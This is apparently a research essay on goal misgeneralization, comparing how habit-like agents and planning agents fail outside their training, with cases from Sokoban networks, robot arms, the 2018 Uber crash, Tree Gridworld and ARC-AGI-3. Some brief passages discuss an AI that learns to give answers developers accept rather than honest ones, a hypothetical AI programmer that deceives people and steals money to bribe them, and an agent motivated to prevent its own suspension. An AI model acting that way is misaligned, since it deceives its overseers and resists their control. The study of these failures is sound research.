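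The networks had few layers and no memory, which leaves little room for search. The mazes were also easy, eight squares by eight with about a fifth of them walled off. These agents are probably among the best available examples of competent behaviour by habit-like policies in unfamiliar situations. But Brown and Young did not examine how the agents worked internally, and the situations were unfamiliar in only one respect. The same program generated the training and test mazes, so the agents could navigate exactly as before. The experiment shows where an agent goes when its skill is intact, but not whether the skill would survive a harder change. It also used only one kind of network and one learning method, with one run for each training history.

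### Planning that nobody designed

The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* passed a fairly demanding test for planning despite its model-free training. To pass, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To test the last requirement, the researchers had to intervene in the network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Simple classifiers had already identified which patterns of activity represented a plan to step onto a given square from the left, for example, or never to step onto it. The researchers added these patterns to the network to mark the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Adding random patterns of the same size worked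 only about 30% of the time. When the route involved pushing a box, the intervention succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

The same agent formed plans on boards unlike any in its training, including boards with extra boxes and boards where walls appeared or vanished during play. This partly supports the argument about planners, since the agent shows both flexible skill and internal planning.

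Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that it stores its plan in a form that is easy to read. Certain parts of its memory work like maps of the board, one for each direction, and a high value on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square, using weights that encode how each move changes a position. These weights amount to part of a world model. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can form.

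Erasing the stored content of the 59 maps that hold the plan reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kind of structure in four more networks they had trained separately.

The researchers also found that long paths tended to fade before they were complete. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and to get it to solve a 40 by 40 board, they had to multiply by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. An agent can plan soundly and still lose its skill when it needs longer plans than those it practised.

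Memory makes internal planning easier by letting a network spread the work over several moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer Sokoban network began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. The best network with memory had four layers and outperformed the best one without memory, which had eight.

It is unclear whether the agents that failed competently also plan in this way. Sokoban gives an agent an unusually strong reason to plan, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out. In CoinRun and the open mazes, an agent that keeps heading in roughly the right direction will usually get there. The CoinRun network of Langosco and colleagues also had no memory to plan with over several moves. This evidence is not conclusive, because the first Sokoban study reports signs of planning in a network without memory,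 and also in a simplified version of Pac-Man. That study leaves open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

The Sokoban agents show that the label "model-free" is weak evidence against planning, but because they had the right goal, they provide no direct evidence about competent failure. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both state that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned search process. Their experiments are consistent with this, and it is the most natural reading of the results for the small maze networks, but no single experiment demonstrates both a wrong goal and an absence of planning.

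In theory, even an optimal agent can have the wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider agents that act optimally, by the standard of their training objective, under every possible change to their environment. They imagine an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The AI may learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would accept as true. Either way, it earns full reward as long as the developers' checks are correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that the AI learns to be honest. An agent that stayed optimal under every change would almost certainly need a correct causal model of its environment,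 in line with the earlier theorem about adaptable agents. The experiments are far from that extreme, since their agents kept their skill through a few mild changes.

### The missing comparison

The argument about planners is that, given the same wrong goal and the same change in conditions, a planner should do more damage than a habit-like policy. A limited search of the literature found no experiment that tests this directly. The studies of competent failure used model-free agents and did not compare them with planners, and studies of planners under changed conditions have mostly tested whether the planners still work.

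Planning agents often do not stay competent outside the training distribution. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), agents planned with learned world models on tasks such as Push-T, in which they push a T-shaped block into position. Slight changes to features such as colour, shape, size or background sharply reduced most agents' success. Their goals had not changed, so these were capability failures.

Changing the goal can have the same effect. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on new tasks built from familiar parts. Each position and action occurs in the training data, but the expert recordings rarely contain the combinations the new task needs. A model trained on Push-T did badly at Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary movement on a flat surface. Similar failures occurred across several environments and types of world model. A planner should be able to switch goals and plan again. The tic-tac-toe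 program did this when somebody reversed the rules, but it had a perfect model of its game. These agents had learned only about the places where experts tend to go.

The relative size of *q* for habit-like policies and planners is unknown, because different researchers made different changes to different tasks. The CoinRun agent kept running and jumping when its coin moved, while the planners failed after a change of colour, but this doesn't show that habit-like policies are more robust and so more prone to competent failure. CoinRun agents also fail when the contrast of the image changes, and the planners might have coped with an object in an unusual place.

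## Whether incompetent failure is harmless

The argument against planners assumes that incompetent failure does little damage. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast agents that use their skills to pursue the wrong objective with agents "simply failing to do anything useful". The sphere-visiting agent fits this contrast, but only because standing still carried no penalty in its game. In terms of the expected-loss model, the game's designers had set Li close to zero.

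Agents also fail out of distribution in different ways. Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a bowl on a cabinet, and someone asks it to put a plate there instead. The arm may freeze or flail. It may reach for the spot where the bowl usually stands and close its gripper on air. Or it may find the bowl, pick it up cleanly and set it on the cabinet, leaving the plate where it was. Flailing is plainly incompetent, but delivering the bowl is harder to classify. In the best available study of such failures, behaviour like delivering the bowl is far more common than flailing.

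### Robot arms that do the wrong task well

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models. These neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. This training does not require them to predict a movement's consequences, so they probably belong near the habit end of Shah's spectrum, although the study did not look for hidden planning.

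The main model, π0.5, succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts on four sets of simulated tasks from its training. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, success fell to between 9% and 47%, and when they changed the task itself, to between 11% and 53%. The new tasks were feasible. On the set where π0.5 succeeded in 11% of attempts, a scripted program given every object's location succeeded in 90 of 100.

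To find out what the policy did instead, a human observer labelled 381 further trials with altered instructions or scenes:

| What π0.5 did | Trials | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept to the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Carried out another task from its training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined pieces of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

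π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials. A second observer independently labelled 117 of the trials and agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. The 69% probably understates the problem, because in 90 of the trials the familiar movement could still be correct, for example when the target had moved by only 10 cm. In the other 291, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour 87% of the time and did what the change required only 10% of the time.

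The arm often finished the familiar task, too. It completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials that named a new destination, and the original task in 28 of 33 trials with a new verb. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, a model with a different design, followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 trials and lost coherence in 13%.

These policies do respond to language. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different familiar task in 21 of 30 trials. The policies also respond to what the camera sees. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that such models tend to perform the task that goes with a scene even when the instruction is empty, and that removing the object used in that task makes them much better at following a changed instruction. The familiar object seems to trigger the behaviour, much as the sight of a lever can for a rat.

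Chen and colleagues trace the failure to the demonstrations. In training, each instruction went with nearly the same movement every time, so a policy could do well by using the instruction as a label for a stored movement:

π(a | s, ℓ) ≈ π(a | k(ℓ))

Here *a* is the movement, *s* is the scene, ℓ is the instruction, and k(ℓ) is the training instruction that ℓ most resembles. The right-hand side does not depend on the scene, so this policy is much like the tic-tac-toe table.

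π0.5 did, however, adjust its reach to an object's position, which a pure lookup table would not do. In nine trials, the researchers kept the instruction unchanged, put a different object where the named object usually stood, and shifted it by 10 cm. In all nine, the arm followed the object to its new position and picked it up, even though it was not the object named in the instruction.

### Competent or incompetent?

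The arm failed competently, judging by its movements. It still grasped and carried skillfully and corrected for the shift, but it did a task nobody had asked for.

Shah and colleagues' definition gives a less clear answer because it also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. Choosing a movement from the instruction and the scene together is a skill that π0.5 may never have learned. In that case, π0.5 failed because it lacked a capability, and its fluent movements hide this. The quick-tuning test could help decide, but Chen and colleagues trained new models on different data instead of briefly tuning the ones that had failed.

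An experiment on the networks' internal states suggests that choosing a task and carrying it out are partly separate. At every step, the researchers replaced the state that guides π0.5's movements with one computed from another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 control trials. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the inserted state included a frozen picture of a different scene. The state functions partly as a goal, because it helps determine which object the arm moves toward. But the researchers did not test whether the arm would work around a person or an obstacle to finish the task.

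The results support the claim that an agent outside its training distribution will tend to fall back on familiar behaviour. They give less support to the assumption that this behaviour is safe, because behaviour that was safe in the scenes where the agent learned it may not be safe elsewhere. For example, a kitchen robot's habit of always putting the pan on the same burner is harmless while that burner is off, but can cause harm once someone lights it.

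### When doing nothing is dangerous

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

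| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
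| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of that kind usually do. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been crossing for several seconds as a new object with no history. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

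The prediction came too late for the car to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. The car therefore had to start braking more than two seconds before the impact to stop before reaching her, when the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the next lane.

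The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the pause. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision entirely, not when it could only make one less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

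The car's planning software predicted where other objects would go, compared those paths with its own route and changed the route if they crossed. Shortly before the emergency, it had generated a plan to steer around her. The records contain no evidence of a wrong goal, but the planner's model of its surroundings was wrong. The crash shows that incompetence can kill, but because the car was planning, it is not evidence of a fault peculiar to habits.

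A more reflex-like system might have done better. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

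### How quickly people can step in

Uber expected a human operator to take over in an emergency. While the car was moving that night, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

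According to the investigators, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same software error could then have done little or no harm. The harm a failure does therefore depends partly on the people around the system, and good performance can make them less careful. Investigators described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also removed a safeguard the previous autumn by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one.

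### Damage that cannot be undone

Some mistakes destroy the conditions for correcting them. In Tree Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues built, a model-free agent moves around a grid with ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the grid. When *n* trees are left and *n* is less than ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step is:

r = max(r_min, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log(11))

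With nine trees left, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step is 29%. With one left, it is about 9%, and with none left, it falls to r_min, which the researchers set at one in a million. Chopping the last tree earns 1 point but lengthens the average wait for another from about 12 steps to a million.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so the grid stayed nearly full and its incompetence did no harm. As it improved, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and it stripped most of the 256 copies of the grid in which it was learning. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the trees mostly alone until there were at least seven. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the trees never came back, and the agent could not benefit from a better policy.

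Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, with "chop trees as fast as possible" as the wrong goal. It also looks like incompetence, since the agent ruined its own future reward, and a planner with a correct model of regrowth would have spared the last trees. Either way, a tiny difference in the regrowth rate determined whether the damage was temporary or permanent.

### Is competent failure still worse?

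Someone who ranks competent failure as worse can accept all these cases and still argue that incompetent failures are visible, limited in scope and likely to become rarer. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to come from models that actively trick people into believing all is well. They imagine an AI programmer whose real goal is to have people approve its code, and which steals billions of dollars to bribe them. A confused agent does not conceal its failure or raise money to continue it. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* adds that capability failures may disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures get worse.

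These cases are evidence against the claim about visibility. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and its only warning of the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact. The robot arm's wrong movements look much like its successful ones, and a tester who only reworded the instructions would have seen scores above 90%. In Tree Gridworld, the agent's reward peaked just before the trees ran out. These failures were easier to investigate afterwards because nobody was hiding them, but that doesn't help much when the damage is already permanent.

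Improving a system can remove breakdowns, though not automatically. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

The robot policies gained little from more of the same training. When Chen and colleagues increased the demonstrations from a quarter of the full set to all of it, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. Further training with rewards raised success in training from about 80% to 88%, but changed scores on those harder tests by less than 4 points.

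Demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements helped much more. On a physical robot arm, a model trained on 400 demonstrations with the objects in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A model trained on 400 demonstrations matched in pairs and spread over four layouts succeeded in 35 of 40. Similarly, moving the coin around during training corrected a competent failure in CoinRun. In both cases the developers had to know what to vary, so it is doubtful that capability failures will fade with scale alone while wrong goals need special care.

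The claim that breakdowns are limited is stronger but not certain, because many systems can share one fault. All of Uber's test cars of that model ran the same software. Shah and colleagues also describe a possible cascade, in which a change in the world makes a few AI systems fail, and their failures push the world further from what other systems were trained on. They are discussing systems with wrong goals, but breakdowns could spread in the same way. Still, Uber suspended its road tests the day after the crash, and its software did nothing to prevent this. An agent that was skilfully pursuing a wrong goal and could foresee the suspension would have had a reason to try to prevent it.

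## Whether language-model agents act from habit or by planning

The robot arm that kept delivering the bowl went straight from a picture and an instruction to a movement. A language-model agent usually writes before it acts. It may list several options, work out where each would lead, and reject one in favor of another. If this in-context reasoning is the planning it appears to be, the agent should stay competent under changes that make the arm fail, and the argument about planning agents applies to it. If the text is only another learned reaction, the agent should fail much as the arm did.

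The training method doesn't settle whether a language-model agent acts from habit or by planning. Developers train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and then usually reward it for good answers. Neither stage includes a separate planner, and each token is in a sense a reaction to the text so far. But a series of reactions can carry out a calculation that no single reaction performs. For example, someone who has memorized only the times tables can use them to multiply, on paper, two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

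In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) built a small version of this. They trained small networks by ordinary next-token prediction on single steps of a puzzle, then ran them in a loop with an external memory in place of the paper. In one puzzle, the only move is to flip the top few pancakes of a stack, and the pancakes must end up in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The network finds the largest pancake that is out of place, flips it to the top, then flips it down to its position, writing out the stack after each flip. From top to bottom, a stack might go from 3-1-4-2 to 4-1-3-2, 2-3-1-4, 3-2-1-4 and finally 1-2-3-4. The networks solved over 99% of new problems of this kind.

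This network has a world model, since it predicts the result of every flip, but it follows a recipe and never compares one flip with another. In mazes, a similar loop did carry out a search, going down one corridor and backing out of dead ends. Next-token prediction can therefore produce either behavior. But Futuhi and Sturtevant supplied the procedure in both cases, so their results don't show what a language model does when it isn't given one.

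### Three answers

On the *habit view*, in-context reasoning is also habit. It sounds like planning because the agent repeats patterns from training data that contain a great deal of planning. The best evidence comes from small models whose reasoning reads like planning but doesn't help them solve the problem. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters attempted Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Before any special training, it wrote many valid backtracking steps but still couldn't solve the problems.

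On the *planner view*, a language-model agent is a planning agent while it runs, because the agent as a whole predicts results, compares them and chooses, even though it produces each token as a reaction to the preceding text. The best evidence for this view is success on problems the model can't have memorised, especially if it reasons for longer on harder ones.

The *mixed view* is that learned habits determine when the agent plans and what goal it plans for, and the agent then uses planning to work out how to reach that goal. Such an agent would resemble Barnett's switch-case agent with planners among its routines. The best evidence for this view is that some agents reason quite well about the wrong problem.

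Suppose an agent has filed thousands of expense claims on one web form, where a green button submits the claim. The company then changes the form so that the green button deletes the claim, and adds a note explaining the change. On the habit view, the agent writes a fluent paragraph about submitting the claim and presses the green button. On the planner view, it reads the note, predicts the deletion and looks for another way to submit. On the mixed view, the result depends on whether anything prompts the agent to treat the form as new. If nothing does, it may plan carefully and still press the green button, and extra time to think won't help because it will be planning for the old form.

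### Planning problems in disguise

Researchers usually write planning problems in a formal language that lists what must be true before each action and what becomes true afterwards. Replacing every name with a random string doesn't change the problem for a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the names' meanings. An agent that relied on knowing how people talk about blocks, for example, can no longer use that knowledge.

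Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested a small model on a harder change, to problems with entirely new rules. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 40,000 problems with worked plans, drawn from ten domains such as ferry transport and car parking. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two domains that were not in the fine-tuning data.

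In unseen domains, the model's plans rarely broke the rules, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned what a legal action looks like in general, but had learned which actions lead towards the goal only in the domains it was trained on. Its performance also depended on format. When the researchers trained it on plans without step numbers and brackets, its Blocksworld score was 4%, compared with 90% in the usual format. Rewarding it for any plan that worked, rather than for matching the reference plan, raised that score to 92% but left its score in the unseen domains at zero.

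An older case looks even more like habit. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a fine-tuned model on a version of Blocksworld with renamed actions, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "succumb" for "put down". The model tended to output the original Blocksworld actions instead of following the new rules, and none of its plans was valid. The tic-tac-toe table failed in the same way after the rules of the game were reversed.

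These failures are good evidence about models that learn to write out plans, but not about frontier models, because Belcamino and colleagues' model is tiny by current standards and learned to write out its plan without reasoning first. They present the result as a severe gap in their own setting and don't claim that it applies to fine-tuning in general.

Much larger models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. A program checked every plan. The 2026 revision of the paper gives these results, with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner, for comparison:

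| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every language model in the table did worse when meaningless strings replaced familiar words, so those words had been helping. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse, and it nearly matched the conventional planner on these altered problems.

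Recognition doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised puzzles, though a defender of the habit view could argue that the model recognised them and then did what it always does with such puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning. It regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones.

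The model also reasoned at much greater length about the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. Misleading names lengthened its reasoning so much that it needed a larger reasoning budget to do well. The planner view predicts this, since an agent that has to work out the meaning of each action should take longer than one that remembers it.

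### A planner or a good recipe?

Long reasoning need not involve any comparison of options. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied how Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grows with the problem. In one of their examples, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Clearing each takes two actions, and the final move takes two more:

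shortest plan = 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 steps

On problems it solved, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which comes to roughly 1,000 tokens here. The ratio hardly changed with the size or type of problem. Failed attempts were often the longest, as if the model had run out of tokens.

Bohnet and colleagues take the constant ratio as evidence that the model simulates the problem step by step. That is plausible, but following a recipe would also produce a constant ratio, because a rule such as "clear whatever is on top, then stack" takes the same effort at every step. A search through alternatives usually takes disproportionately more effort as problems grow. In a footnote, the researchers concede they can't rule out that the model is repeatedly applying a pattern.

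They also made the recipe less suitable by putting two goal blocks in each tower. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, compared with 21% in the simpler version. (Even the 21% fits poorly with their claim that the model's plans are optimal whenever it succeeds.) The valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to have fallen back on a clumsier method instead of searching for a better one.

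Yet the recipe carried over to a problem that looked quite different. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about detaching and attaching the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks. The model still found shortest plans for large problems, though it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks, and it had solved ordinary problems with more than 100. So it could work out that a familiar recipe applied to an unfamiliar problem and then follow it faithfully. This fits the mixed view better than either of the others.

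Names chosen to mislead a language model impair its planning more than random names do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a second language model to invent misleading names, which cut success by more than 70% in some older or openly available reasoning models. These models showed some understanding of the disguised rules, but they reasoned worse and corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Obadinma and Zhu interpret this as a gap between understanding how a task works and being able to plan in it.

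### Games without instructions

All these problems came with written rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid, the agent sees the grid and the available actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as winning, model how the game responds and plan. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need on their first attempt. When Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March, humans could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

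At that point, good performance on a known game was little evidence that a model could play an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with software that people had tailored to that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings and reasoning traces from the two models and was published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. It reports that both models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules that belonged to those games. In a game about dipping a container in paint, by its fourth move Opus 4.7 had found the button that turned the container, and by its sixth the one that poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand or flooding.

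Opus and GPT-5.5 failed differently. In one game, Opus solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. This is good evidence for the mixed view, because Opus misidentified the game from a learned association and then acted confidently on that mistake. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but did not commit to any and barely reached the stage of planning.

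Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at its release in September. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative set-up uses the developer's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

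| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

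Astra's notes look like a planner's. It devised a compact notation for where objects were and how they interacted, then listed its intended moves in order. In a separate test that let it write code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another to model the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and trial and error would have taken more actions than Astra used.

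Even Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds symbolic world models. He says the key question is how robust this ability is.

### Does the written reasoning do the planning?

A plan on the page is weak evidence that the plan guides the agent. It's more informative to alter or remove the reasoning and see whether the agent acts differently. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

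| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score in the standard set-up more than tripled from low reasoning effort to maximum, which suggests that the reasoning helps. But Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little, and when it used the memory features, it needed almost none.

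Setting reasoning effort to "none" switches off less than it seems to, so that result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that in-context reasoning does the planning. In the standard set-up, Astra could still write notes to itself, and those notes could contain a plan. The run without reasoning effort also cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, so it hardly saved any work. Perhaps with effort set to "none" Astra did its thinking in notes that it kept, while at low effort it did its thinking in private text that the set-up discarded. This is a guess, and the network may also plan internally without writing anything, as the Sokoban agents did.

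Agents score much lower when their private reasoning is discarded between moves. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 percentage points more with the memory features than without them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar earlier result with GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, Sol solved all six levels of the paint game that had defeated the models in May. If the reasoning were only commentary, discarding it should not lower scores. However, both comparisons also switched on the condensing of long histories, so some of the gain may come from better record-keeping.

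In a third experiment, reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models make their world model explicit by writing each game's rules as a program, testing the program against past moves, and planning inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% in the usual set-up, without any retraining. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher effort and kept the better result, but the gap is still very large. The same network can do badly in a new game or plan its way through it, depending on how people arrange its work, so "habit-like" and "planning" describe the whole agent better than they describe the network.

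Training a model to backtrack also changes what it can solve. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 29% of Blocksworld problems after training on correct solutions only, and 50% after training on examples that included mistakes and corrections. Across three runs, the second version could solve nearly 700 problems that the first could not, but backtracking helped with just over 11% of those. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from a habit of making better first choices.

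When researchers replaced the Sokoban network's plan, it took the other route. None of these experiments repeats that test on a frontier model. The test is hard for outsiders to run because companies often hide the full reasoning. Even Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning from the public interface. So there is good evidence that frontier agents do worse on unfamiliar tasks without their written reasoning, but little evidence about whether a particular plan in that reasoning controls the next action.

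### Where the skill gives out

The habit view no longer fits the best models. An agent that only repeated familiar patterns could not get nearly perfect scores in games whose rules it has to discover. The planner view describes what these models do at their best, but it doesn't explain why misleading names hurt the performance of models that partly understood the rules so much, or why Opus 4.7 kept playing by the rules of another game. The mixed view explains both the high scores and these failures. It may fit the newest models less well than those of early 2026, since Astra seems to have been much better at noticing that a game was new.

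Language models' planning skill has limits even in formal problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 planetary-rover problems that used ordinary names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. As problems became very large, Gemini 3 Pro usually went from good plans to no valid plan, without producing mediocre plans in between, so a user who tested it only on smaller problems would not see the failure coming.

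Cheaper models are much further behind. In October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%. Yet all three scored between 61% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles. They can reason about a new puzzle they are shown, but can't yet discover how an unfamiliar game works. Many agents in everyday use run on models like these because they cost less.

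The games are also much tidier than most work. The same action in the same position always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. These tasks were not necessarily far from the models' training, so the results may reflect a general lack of skill more than a loss of skill in new situations.

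In the expected-loss model, *q*, the chance that an agent keeps its skill, is therefore close to one for the best agents in a new game with fixed rules, provided they can keep their working. It is close to zero for Haiku 5.5 in the same game. Nobody has measured it well for open-ended work in unfamiliar surroundings. Where *q* is high, the damage an agent might do depends mainly on the goal it brings. You can't tell which goal that is from a perfect score in a game, because the designers reward only goals they intended.

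## Whether language models carry wrong goals into new situations

To find out which goal a language model has learned, researchers need a situation where the intended goal and another goal require different actions. The two best-known early cases of an apparent wrong goal are from 2022, and both could be something milder.

### "What's 6?"

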